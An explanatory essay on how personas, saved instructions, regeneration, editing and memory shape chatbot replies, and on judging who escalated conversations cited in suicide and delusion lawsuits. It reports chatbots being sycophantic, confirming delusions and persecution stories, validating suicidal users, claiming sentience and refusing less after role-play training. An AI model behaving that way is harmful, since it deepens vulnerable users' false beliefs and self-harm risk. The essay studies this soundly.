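# How users shape chatbot replies through personas, custom instructions, regeneration and editing, and what this means for judging who escalated a conversation

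## How a chatbot reply is produced and where the user can intervene

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the companion characters on Character.AI all run on large language models, neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. People use them for homework, coding and company, and for advice when they are unwell or alone. Some of these conversations have preceded a suicide or a delusion, and families have sued over them. Hamit (2026), in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*, reported that one family's lawyers put the number of similar suits against OpenAI in one coordinated California proceeding at 18.

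Much of the argument in these cases depends on the transcript, the written record of what the user and chatbot wrote to each other. In a phone call, each side speaks once and in order, but chatbot users can change how the conversation unfolds. They can write the character the chatbot plays, save instructions that apply to every chat, regenerate a reply until they like it, and rewrite what is already in the conversation. A harmful transcript may therefore show a model leading a user or a user leading a model, or it may not contain enough to tell which.

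### From a message to a reply

Take an invented user who types: "My sister hasn't answered my texts for three days. Is she angry with me?"

The software always puts the question about the sister at the end of the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply. The system prompt, which contains instructions from the company or app that users seldom see, comes near the front. There may also be a character definition (the text that tells a companion chatbot whom to play and how to speak), custom instructions that the user has saved in the settings, and memory, meaning facts or past chats that the product has stored. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, just before the question. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots and mental health, lists much the same parts: the user's prompt, the conversation history,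 system prompts and a memory store that may hold personal details.

The model uses this context to calculate how likely each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) is to come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ the next token. The software draws one token at random, favouring likelier ones, adds it to the context, and repeats the calculation to extend the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. The same message can get quite different replies because a reply that begins with "She" will probably soon diverge from one that begins with "Three days".

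In a simplified, made-up example, 70 per cent of the probability falls on replies that reassure the user, 20 per cent on replies that ask a question about the sister, and 10 per cent on replies that agree she is angry. For a real product, an outsider could estimate these figures only by generating many replies from the same context.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the random draw with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, tries to guess it, gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. If the user then regenerates that reply (asks for another reply to the same message), the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues say the same of the persona, the character a chatbot presents. The model maintains a range of possible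 characters, and the conversation narrows that range. How often the product gives an alarming reply in a particular context would therefore be much better evidence about the product than one such reply in a transcript, which does not reveal what the chatbot "really thought" all along.

The paper is about base models, which companies have not yet adjusted for conversation. Commercial chatbots go through further training, often on human ratings of replies, and Dohnány and colleagues argue that such ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user. This training shifts the probabilities, but the software still draws from them. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot with a hidden internal monologue could write down its object at the start of the game and stick to it. Many current products generate hidden reasoning before they reply, so the twenty-questions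 demonstration may fail on some of them.

### What users can change, and what they can only choose

Some user actions change the context, which changes the probabilities of possible replies. Others only choose among replies that the software has drawn from the same probabilities.

Everything the user sets up before the chat alters the context. If our user had saved the instruction "Be blunt and don't comfort me", the split for the same question might be 35, 25 and 40 instead of 70, 20 and 10. A character definition for a jealous best friend or a stored memory of a quarrel in May would also change the split. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Free and Go users can save instructions of up to 1,500 characters, and users on other plans can save up to 5,000. The user's plan also affects which model produces the reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*,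 the "Think" option for free users runs GPT-5.6 Luna, while the "Pro" setting runs GPT-6 Astra.

During the chat, the user influences replies through the wording of each message. "Why is she punishing me?" assumes a hostility that "Is she angry with me?" leaves open, so the likely replies differ. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the opening description of a character is short and that a long conversation extends or overwrites it, so a user can "deliberately or unwittingly" coax the chatbot into a part its designers never intended. The chatbot's own replies accumulate in the context alongside the user's messages and have the same kind of effect.

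The user can also regenerate a reply. Amazon Web Services' guide for people who build chatbot interfaces, *Response regeneration* (Cloudscape Design System, 2025), likens this to shuffling a deck of cards. The model gets the same input and the software samples again, so the 70–20–10 split doesn't change. But a user who generates five replies has about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing at least one that agrees the sister is angry, compared with 10 per cent for a single reply. If the user keeps that reply and continues the conversation, it becomes part of the context, and every later probability depends on it.

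Similar-looking controls can work differently. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu with "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". The last two give the model a new instruction. If the user types "try again" into the message box instead, Cloudscape Design System treats it as a new message, which the model receives along with the reply the user disliked.

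Users can also change earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users edit any of their own messages, retry any reply, and continue from an earlier point in a new chat. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Character.AI users can edit the chatbot's replies, which are then labeled "edited". Later replies build on words the model did not produce. These controls change over time. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from the time of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, users complained that they could no longer edit a message once they had sent the next one, though one of them could still edit freely on a phone. Anyone reconstructing a conversation has to find out which controls the app offered in the version used.

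| What the user does | When | Effect on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a character definition | Before the chat | Changes them for every reply |
| Saves custom instructions | Before, or partway through | Changes them for every later reply |
| Lets the product use memory | Before | Changes them wherever the product adds a memory to the context |
| Picks a plan, model or effort setting | Before or during | Changes them, since a different model or procedure does the calculating |
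| Sends a message | During | Changes them for the next reply and those after it |
| Regenerates with no added request | After a reply | None for that reply; later replies depend on the version the user keeps |
| Asks for a shorter or fuller version, or types "try again" | After a reply | Changes them, because the request adds to what the model reads |
| Edits an earlier message | After a reply | Changes them from that message on |
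| Rewrites the chatbot's reply | After a reply | Changes them from that reply on |
| Abandons a branch | After a reply | None by itself; it settles which context continues |

### A transcript is one path through a tree

The last row of the table needs a picture. A branch is one of several continuations that come into being when a user edits a message or regenerates a reply. Shanahan and colleagues draw the whole conversation as a tree, in which many continuations lead off from every point and each draw follows one of them. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) has the phrase "a multiverse of possible conversations branching into the future". Most of those branches never become text. Regenerating and editing turn a few more of them into text, and the conversation about the sister might end up like this:

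```
question about the sister
├── reply that reassures               discarded
├── reply that asks a question         discarded
└── reply that she is angry            kept
    ├── follow-up: should I call her?  edited away
    └── follow-up: did she plan this?  kept
        └── reply that it fits         kept
```

A transcript of the kept path contains four of the seven entries. In it, the chatbot accuses the sister at the first opportunity and then confirms a plan. The full tree shows that the chatbot reassured the user in its first draft, asked a question in its second, and agreed that the sister was angry only in its third. The tree is less favorable to the company in another respect, because it also shows that a worried person could get the accusation within three tries.

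A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations from nineteen users. Each time the software sampled a chatbot message in those logs, it could have drawn a different one.

### What it means to steer

A party steers a conversation if the conversation would have gone differently had that party acted otherwise. Quoting a bad reply is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot steered the conversation. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that even when a reply seems to encourage a delusion, the user's thinking might have taken the same course after a different reply, and that contradicting a delusion outright often does not work. They add that radio and television have shaped the content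 of people's delusions without necessarily causing them.

"Otherwise" also needs a specific meaning. One can compare the accusing reply with a reassuring one, a refusal to discuss the sister, or an evening without a chatbot, and the verdict may differ depending on the comparison. Two people who disagree about a case may simply be making different comparisons.

Both parties can steer the same conversation. Say the outcome of interest is that, twenty messages later, the conversation treats the sister as part of a plot. The user can follow up neutrally or suspiciously, and the chatbot can cast doubt or play along. Suppose the chances of the plot are these:

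| | Chatbot casts doubt | Chatbot plays along |
|---|---|---|
| User follows up neutrally | 2% | 10% |
| User follows up suspiciously | 15% | 60% |

With a suspicious user and a chatbot that played along, the chance of escalation was 60 per cent. A neutral user would have lowered it to 10 per cent, so the user's choice added 50 points. A doubting chatbot would have lowered it to 15 per cent, so the chatbot's behaviour added 45. These contributions total 95 points, but the worst and best cases are only 58 points apart. The total is larger because most of the risk came from the combination, and either party could have removed most of it alone. It may therefore be impossible to say what percentage of an escalation was the user's doing.

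Something like this mixture occurs in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of them worked. In some, users repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, and the assistant supplied scripts that included emojis and the hour to send them. In others, the assistant endorsed stories of persecution with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Severe distortion of reality was a risk in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher than usual rate of thumbs-up, so some users apparently liked the replies. But Sharma and colleagues rated what the conversations could lead to without comparing this with what other replies would have led to, so their figures don't show how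 much of the steering came from the user and how much from the chatbot.

### Who introduced it, who intensified it, who is responsible

A reader can find out who introduced a theme by looking for its first appearance, but only if they have the whole context. In the transcript about the sister, the chatbot is the first to say outright that she is angry. If the user had saved an instruction such as "assume people are hiding things from me", the suspicion would have come from the user, and someone reading only the messages would not know.

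Showing that one side intensified a conversation requires the comparison that defines steering, which a count of messages does not provide. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3 per cent of user messages. Those figures could result from chatbots leading their users, chatbots echoing their users at greater length, or each side reinforcing the other.

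Responsibility depends on the company's duties, which depend on what it knew, what it promised, whether the user was a child or visibly ill, and what a safer design would have cost. Even if the user introduced a theme and intensified it, the company may still be responsible for a product that continued it. Several of the lawsuits make this argument. Kristie Carrier, the Canadian mother in Hamit's report, alleges that OpenAI's systems neither ended her daughter's conversations about self-harm nor flagged them for human review, which could be true regardless of who raised the subject. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), brought over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini on a school laptop, includes claims of defective design and failure to warn.

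### What families and companies say

The families say the models led the conversations. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who died in October 2025, alleges that Gemini spent weeks building an elaborate delusional fantasy, CTV News reported. Carrier alleges that ChatGPT at first directed her daughter to emergency services, and that updates meant to make it sound more human then deepened the conversations. Her claim is about steering in the strict sense because it compares two versions of the product with the same user, though the user's condition and the length of the history may also have changed. Research gives the families some support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* reports sycophancy in chats with both GPT-4o and GPT-5. Dohnány and colleagues, who think the harm arises from the interaction between user and chatbot, warn that causes are hard to infer from individual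 reports.

The companies say that the records look different in full. The best-known example is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that his family's complaint used "selective portions" of his chats. In its court filing, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). TechSpot quoted OpenAI as also blaming his "misuse" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else", PC Gamer reported.

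Google's spokesperson described the Gavalas chats as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. The same article reports the family's allegation that Gemini did not refer Gavalas to a crisis hotline. Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini referred him to one many times. The complete log should settle at least that dispute.

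A company that blames the user may mean that the user wrote the worst text, requested it or selected it, and each claim requires different records. Character.AI has said that Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, rewrote some of his chatbot's replies. To prove a claim like that, a company needs the edit history. To prove that a user requested the text, for instance by setting up a role-play, it needs the saved instructions and the early messages. To prove that a user selected the text, it needs the discarded replies. If the company says the user requested or selected the text, families can respond that the model was still likely enough to produce it that a distressed person could reach it. They cannot say this about words the user typed in the chatbot's place, but they can still ask why the chatbot continued from them.

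## Companion characters that users write

Companion apps let people define a chatbot's character before a conversation begins. Character.AI, the best known of these apps, had more than 20 million monthly users in late 2024. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected the pages of about three million of its characters, which users had made for themselves and for strangers to talk to. When one of these characters encourages a delusion or a suicide, the company can respond that a user wrote the character. The strength of that defense depends on what the character's definition contains and which user wrote it.

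### What goes into a character

The early 2025 version of Character.AI's guide for creators, *character book*, describes a Quick mode that takes less than a minute and an Advanced mode with more fields. Lee and Joseph explain the main fields. The creator picks a name and a short description, which appear together in listings. The greeting is the character's opening message, which the user sees and the model receives as the start of the conversation. A long description of up to 500 characters covers traits, history and mannerisms. The "Definition" field holds up to 32,000 characters of any other information the creator wants to give the model. According to Techopedia, creators can fill it with sample dialogue that teaches the chatbot how to respond.

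The person chatting can add a description of themselves, which Character.AI calls a "Persona". *character book* lists four things that influence a reply: the Persona, the character's own fields, users' ratings of earlier replies, and the current conversation. The guide warns creators that a character built to play a word game may go along if the user changes the subject.

According to the user guide for Storychat, another companion app, a character's description affects replies most. The first message also has a large effect, and the scenario and example dialogue affect replies too. The short bio, which helps people decide whether to open the chat, has no effect because the model never receives it. Entries in a "lorebook" reach the model only when a keyword comes up.

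Here is a harmless character, invented for illustration, and the user who talks to her:

| Field | Text | Effect on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Marta | Tells the model whom to play |
| Short bio | Retired lighthouse keeper. Good listener. | None on Storychat |
| Description | Kept a lighthouse for thirty years. Blunt, fond of people, slow to worry. | Large |
| Greeting | "Kettle's on. What's the weather been doing to you?" | Large, since it sets the voice |
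| Example dialogue | Asked about a late ferry, Marta replies: "Ferries are late. Eat something." | Shows how she talks |
| Lorebook entry for "sister" | Marta lost touch with her own sister in 1988. | None until someone types "sister" |
| User's self-description | Jo, 24, worries easily, has one sister. | Tells the model whom it is talking to |

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a research project that simulates companion chats, shows one way of putting these pieces into the context. In its prompt, the project tells the model that it is a character, gives the character's name, description and personality, and asks the model to maintain the character's identity, relationship, personality and speaking style. Commercial apps may arrange these pieces differently.

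SillyTavern is a program that connects character files to whatever model the user chooses. Its documentation advises creators to write a long greeting, which is the character's first message, because the character is then less likely to give very short replies later.

### What one phrase can change

Jo asks Marta the question from the earlier example, whether three days without a reply to her texts means her sister is angry. A chatbot playing no character might reply that people go quiet for many reasons and suggest a phone call. Marta might reply: "Three days is nothing. I once went three weeks without a word from the mainland. Ring her on Sunday."

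If the creator replaces "slow to worry" with "fiercely protective of her friends", a likely reply is "Three days? After all you've done for her? I'd want to know who's been talking to her."

The definition doesn't mention a grievance against the sister or anyone turning her against Jo. The model added both, because protective characters in fiction often talk that way. The phrase made the accusation more likely, but another model, or the same one generating another reply, might have the character ask whether Jo has eaten.

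### Four authors

Jo wrote her self-description and her question. Marta's creator, who may be a stranger to Jo, wrote the lighthouse, the bluntness and the greeting. The company trained or chose the model, wrote the system prompt and decided which characters to host and who could use them. The model generated everything else. "The user wrote the character" is literally true only if Jo created Marta herself.

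In most chats on Character.AI, the user probably didn't write the character. Lee and Joseph found that 1.6 per cent of the characters in their sample, roughly 48,000, accounted for over 80 per cent of all interactions. "Alice the Bully", who greets the user with "Get out of my way, you dweeb", had 259 million chats, and "Psychologist" had 197 million. The creators of these characters can account for only a tiny share of those chats. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on the app, all of which were open to any user.

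A teenager who opens a chat with Alice has chosen a persona but written none of it. The choice still matters, because the name and greeting make it fairly clear what Alice will be like. But people often choose with very little information. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, studied 16 such platforms and report that users can't see the full definition of most characters. On Storychat, the short bio that attracts the user isn't given to the model. Someone who picks "Psychologist" to talk about a bad week can't know what else the creator asked for.

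The stranger also writes a role for the user. Lee and Joseph had two graduate students each rate 300 greetings. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8 per cent of their answers, and more powerful in 16.8 per cent. In one recurring kind of greeting, someone catches the user self-harming and then comforts them, so the theme of self-harm is there before the user types anything. A transcript shows the greeting as the chatbot's first message, so a reader could easily blame the model for a theme that another user introduced, or assume that the person chatting must have asked for it.

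Companies shape these conversations partly by deciding who may chat. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, so cases involving teenagers on that app mostly concern older conversations, including those behind the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, who talked with a *Game of Thrones* character. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that Chub AI, a site where users share characters, chose to block or withdraw its service from Australia after the regulator questioned it about protecting children.

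### Does a persona make a chatbot more harmful?

In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues found that ChatGPT could produce more toxic text when its system prompt assigned it a persona. The models have changed several times since then, and newer studies test the products themselves.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared companion apps and general chatbots in simulated suicidal crises. A language model played six invented people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, at two stages, thinking about suicide and planning it. The study ran ten 20-turn conversations per person and stage on each of eight products or characters, 960 in total. A second model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour in the chatbot's messages, such as validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people. The table gives the share of conversations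 with at least five flags.

| Product or character | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The three Character.AI rows are the most useful because all three characters ran on the same model. The character designed to bully did worse than the one designed to be a friend by only two conversations out of 120. Five flags is a low threshold for chatbots that average about 15, so the percentages may hide some difference. The average counts differ slightly more, from about 15 flags per conversation for the Therapist to about 17 for the Bully. Still, choosing the kindly character made the simulated user very little safer. The Best Friend was the one whose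 flags doubled, from 10.6 to 21.2 per conversation, when the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, though Liao and colleagues caution that the judge may simply react more to explicit material.

The differences in the table can't all be attributed to having a persona. Grok 4.3 had no companion character but scored among the companion apps. The general chatbots also differ from Character.AI in their models, training and system prompts, and Liao and colleagues say that their data can't separate these causes. Testing the Best Friend's definition on GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 would help, but they tested those models only in their default modes. The simulated users adapted to what the chatbot wrote, so no two products faced quite the same conversation. The only judge was an OpenAI model, and it scored one of OpenAI's own products.

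Wei and colleagues designed their study to exclude most of the user's influence. On each of 16 platforms, they picked 100 popular characters and 100 others, and asked each character 50 questions from a set of 5,000, opening a new chat for every question. An automated judge rated 65.1 per cent of the answers unsafe, compared with 17.7 per cent for a group of ordinary models. Because every question started a new chat, long conversations can't explain the gap.

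The size of the gap is less certain. Wei and colleagues chose the harder questions in the benchmark. They also put each question to a character twice in a row and judged the two answers together, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters open with a fixed reply. They expected the repetition to make little difference in most cases, but if the two answers were independent, a 41 per cent chance of an unsafe answer each time would be enough to produce the 65 per cent (1 − 0.59² ≈ 0.65).

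They also found that safety varied between characters and correlated with features such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. A program trained on such features could pick out the less safe characters reasonably well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (which combines how many it found with how often it was right, and 1 is perfect). What creators write probably matters, but a correlation can't show how much, since creators who write cruel characters may also prefer platforms with laxer models.

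The worst characters could be raising the averages. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, avoided that problem by excluding characters such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and choosing two neutral ones on Character.AI, a boyfriend and a girlfriend. Simulated users talked to them across 25 scenarios, and 35.7 per cent of the 1,586 exchanges contained a harmful response. This figure isn't comparable with the 85 per cent for the Best Friend, because it counts single replies rather than whole conversations. It does show that a character can be harmful fairly often even when nothing about its public role involves harm.

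Some of the effect may come from how companies train models to play any character. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers gave Llama 3 8B further training on role-play. Its role-play score rose from 21.50 to 27.62, while its average score on three safety tests fell from 95.06 to 83.32. It became less likely to refuse harmful requests even when playing characters with mostly positive traits, such as Stephen Hawking. This is cleaner evidence than a comparison between products because it compares the same model before and after training. However, the model is small and dates from 2024, and a company with more resources might avoid the loss.

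### Counting harmful characters

Some creators deliberately write harmful characters. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a 2025 report by a company that studies online networks, counted such characters on Character.AI, Chub AI, SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI as of 31 January 2025. It found over 10,000 that sexualised minors or offered role-play doing so. Nearly all were on Chub AI, where 7,140 were labelled for sexualised underage girls and around 4,000 for other scenarios involving minors. Characters built on violent extremism were rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform.

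Graphika describes several kinds of characters that promote eating disorders or self-harm but gives no total. "Buddies" claim to share the user's habits and offer encouragement, while "coaches" use insults and control. Members of online communities devoted to these behaviours build the characters and swap advice about them. One coach on Character.AI had over 5,000 chats and another character of this kind had over 15,000.

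These figures measure what creators advertise. Graphika's analysts searched for keywords, so they would have missed characters with innocent names and could have included some whose replies are milder than their labels. They didn't talk to the characters that sexualised minors. The number of characters is also a poor measure of exposure, since Alice the Bully has had about 50,000 times as many chats as the coach, which has had 5,000. For suicide and delusion, popular friend, partner and therapist characters are likely to matter more than characters built to do harm, because many more people use them. Lee and Joseph judged that most of what they collected was relatively benign fan fiction.

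### When a story stops being a story

Techopedia reported that Character.AI has opened its chats with the disclaimer "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" That is probably enough warning for most users. It is less useful to someone reading the transcript afterwards, because the same words can be a line of fiction or a false assurance.

Suppose Jo asks Marta whether she ever gets lonely, and Marta replies, "Every night since they automated the lamp." To Jo, this is a good line if she is enjoying a story, but confirmation if she has begun to think that someone is really there. She may also move between the two in one evening, playing along at first and later lying awake over it. Only what she writes around the line, or does after it, can show how she took it.

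Graphika found a handful of posts in Reddit companion forums by people troubled that their characters seemed sentient. Other users generally corrected them, which doesn't happen for someone who talks only to the character.

One participant in the Stanford study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* began by generating fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the character was sentient. A reader would be right to call the opening of that log requested fiction and the end a delusion that the chatbot had fed, so their judgment of the log would depend on which part they read. Another participant engaged in repeated sexual role-play and asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, so the chatbot wrote much of its own character definition. After the user had pasted versions of that text into several new conversations, the chatbot claimed to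 show "emergent behavior".

The same difficulty affects the statistics. A language model labelled 21.2 per cent of the chatbot messages in the Stanford logs as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. It was given each message with only the three before it. If a user had set up a story fifty messages earlier, the model might have had no sign of it and could have labelled a character's lines as the chatbot's claims about itself. The percentage therefore doesn't show how many of the claims began as something the user had asked for. A line in character may still have done as much damage as a sincere-sounding one to these nineteen people, all of whom showed signs of delusional thinking.

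This bears on the defence Google's spokesperson offered in the Gavalas case, that the chats were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. That may be how they began. But the defence would be weak unless it were also true of the later messages and there were some evidence that Gavalas still took them as fantasy. If he had stopped treating the story as fiction, a chatbot that stayed in character was no longer giving him what he had asked for.

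### "The user wrote the character, so the user wrote the harm"

The argument is strongest when a user writes their own "coach", fills its definition with sample insults about food and weight, and gets those insults back nearly word for word. That user has almost written the replies themselves. The company may still have a duty to refuse such a definition, but it would be odd to say that the model led the user to the insults.

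Lee and Joseph found long descriptions on only 33 per cent of the characters they collected, and text in the 32,000-character "Definition" field on only 4 per cent. They could collect only what the public pages displayed, so the true shares may be higher. Still, many characters seem to consist of a name, a line of description and a greeting, so the model has to invent nearly everything the character says. Creators who ask for a best friend haven't asked for one who goes along with a suicide plan, nor have those who ask for a boyfriend asked for the harmful replies that Juneja and Lomidze recorded.

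Defenders of the companies can fairly argue that a character definition may be responsible for a line it doesn't contain. A user who describes a character as "cruel and controlling" should expect it to be cruel. That seems right, so the question is how far the definition determined what the model would write.

One could find out by giving the same definition and the same messages to different models many times. If a definition produces an accusation against Jo's sister in 90 of 100 replies from one model and 85 of 100 from another, it nearly amounts to an order, and whoever wrote it is responsible for most of the accusation. If the counts are 30 and 2, the definition didn't settle whether the character would accuse her, and the company that trained the more accusing model bears more of the responsibility. The published safety scores weren't designed to measure this. The judge's instructions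 in *CompanionSafe*, for instance, treat the user's messages as context that can never count as a violation, and a single unsafe reply makes the whole dialogue unsafe. That is a reasonable way to test a product, but the verdict would be the same whether the user had asked for the unsafe reply or objected to it.

All of this assumes that the person in the chat wrote the character's definition. If a stranger wrote it, the argument fails whatever the definition specified, because the user only chose a name from a list and perhaps read a greeting. Some of the harm may then be the stranger's doing, but the stranger does not appear in the transcript as a party to the conversation.

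## Custom instructions, memory and prompts the chatbot helped write

ChatGPT users can influence every later chat without writing a persona, by using custom instructions, tone settings and memory. These usually don't appear in the conversation. Users write some of this text deliberately, the product compiles some of it from old chats, and in at least one case the chatbot wrote it at the user's request.

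### How saved text reaches the model

According to OpenAI, a change to custom instructions takes effect immediately, even in conversations already under way, so a chat can begin under one set of instructions and finish under another. The instructions in a user's settings today may therefore differ from those that influenced an earlier reply. Earlier versions stay in the history of older conversations. A user's data export includes custom instructions, but shared links leave them out.

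Tone settings require less writing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention a menu where users choose a base style and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. A user who turns up the warmth has asked for a warmer tone, but OpenAI decided what "warm" means. OpenAI also changes the default personality, as in January 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a system prompt update. A user who had never opened the settings could have found the chatbot chattier that week.

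Memory can shape a chatbot's replies without the user writing any instructions, because the product draws on what they have typed for other reasons. Jain, Park and colleagues point out that it is unclear how commercial chatbots extract details from old conversations and feed them into new ones (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025).

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that somebody has set up for a purpose, with their own instructions, reference files and tools. As with companion characters on Character.AI, the person chatting often didn't write the instructions. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* explains that custom GPTs don't use saved memory, custom instructions or previous conversations. If Jo, the worried sister from the earlier examples, has saved "Be blunt", that instruction has no effect there. But on the web she can bring a custom GPT into an ordinary chat by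 typing @ and its name, and the chat keeps its existing context. The transcript can then include both replies written under Jo's instructions and replies written under a stranger's.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on 11 December 2026, or on 11 February 2027 for workspaces that have an approved deferral or are under FedRAMP, a US government security programme. People with personal accounts can no longer create them, and OpenAI wants builders to move their instructions into plugins. A family or company that expects a dispute over a conversation with a custom GPT has good reason to copy its instructions now. Even with a copy, the replies may be hard to reproduce, because OpenAI switches a GPT to a similar current model when it withdraws the old one.

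### Which instructions win

These instructions can conflict with each other and with the company's rules. OpenAI ranks them in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gave this order (OpenAI, 2025). The examples involving Jo are invented.

| Level | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Spec that nobody can override | Don't encourage users to cut themselves off from other people |
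| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Different behaviour for younger users |
| Developer | A company building on OpenAI's models, or the builder of a custom GPT | "You are a sleep coach. Don't discuss family disputes." |
| User | Ordinary, unquoted text in the user's messages | "Be blunt with me." |
| Guideline | Defaults that the situation alone can override | Avoid swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |
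| No authority | The chatbot's own messages, quoted text, results from tools | An earlier reply in which the chatbot promised always to take Jo's side |

A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. If Jo types "Be gentle today", that should override "Be blunt" for the rest of the chat.

OpenAI committed, in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, to a rule that customisation and personalisation should never override any principle above the guideline level. Read strictly, the rule gives a custom instruction less authority than the same sentence typed into the chat, even though both come from the user, because users can override some user-level defaults by explicitly asking. Instructions from the builder of a custom GPT have more authority than either, because the builder counts as a developer. If Jo built a GPT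 for herself and put "Be blunt" in its instructions, that would outrank what she later typed to it.

In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Spec's section on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, with examples of how to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate beliefs. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects the company's announcements, records another revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the document around five values and added guidance on context, memory and personalisation. OpenAI still gives each instruction an authority level, but the table above shows the 2025 order, and its details may not apply to a chat from this month.

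An old transcript should be checked against the version of the document on which the model was trained, because OpenAI told its models to follow that version and ignore earlier and later ones. OpenAI also admitted that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, but the ranking is still good evidence of what the company intended at the time. If a reply broke a root rule because a user had asked for it, the product failed by OpenAI's own standard, however much the user steered the conversation.

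### One saved sentence, every later chat

Suppose Jo loses patience with ChatGPT over a bread recipe, saves the instruction "Never contradict me," and forgets about it. When she writes to ChatGPT about her sister three months later, the instruction is still in the context.

The effect of the saved instruction depends on how she writes. "Is she angry with me?" gives the chatbot little to contradict, while "She's ignoring me on purpose" makes a claim it could dispute. If the chatbot agreed with 10 per cent of such claims without the instruction and 25 per cent with it, she should expect about five agreeing replies instead of two over a winter in which she sent 20 such messages.

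These percentages are made up, but there is some evidence that beliefs stated in advance influence a model's replies. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Fanous and colleagues in which models agreed more often when the user's view was in the original question than when the user objected after an answer. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who found that models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third. Neither finding is about saved instructions, which may work differently.

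Jo's instruction asked the chatbot not to contradict her, so a company would be only partly right to say that she asked for agreement. The chatbot could have followed the instruction by replying, "That sounds lonely. When did you last speak to her?", which neither disputes her theory nor supports it. Answering "Yes, she's punishing you" goes further than the instruction required, and adding a motive for the sister goes further still.

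The instruction also covers far more than bread, which was all Jo had in mind. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and not to just say "yes" to everything. A model may push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. This passage is in a root-level section, so Jo's instruction shouldn't have been able to override it. A model following the Spec would defer to her about the bread but still decline to confirm that her sister was plotting against her.

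So I would attribute a limited part of the steering to Jo. Her sentence made agreement more likely, but she did not write the accusation, and when she wrote the sentence she had no reason to think it would affect conversations about her family.

### Memory that the user may never have read

Now suppose Jo has saved no instructions but has mentioned her sister in six chats since the spring, each time because something was wrong. People rarely open a chatbot to report that a relationship is going well. A product that summarises those chats might store the line "Jo's sister often ignores her."

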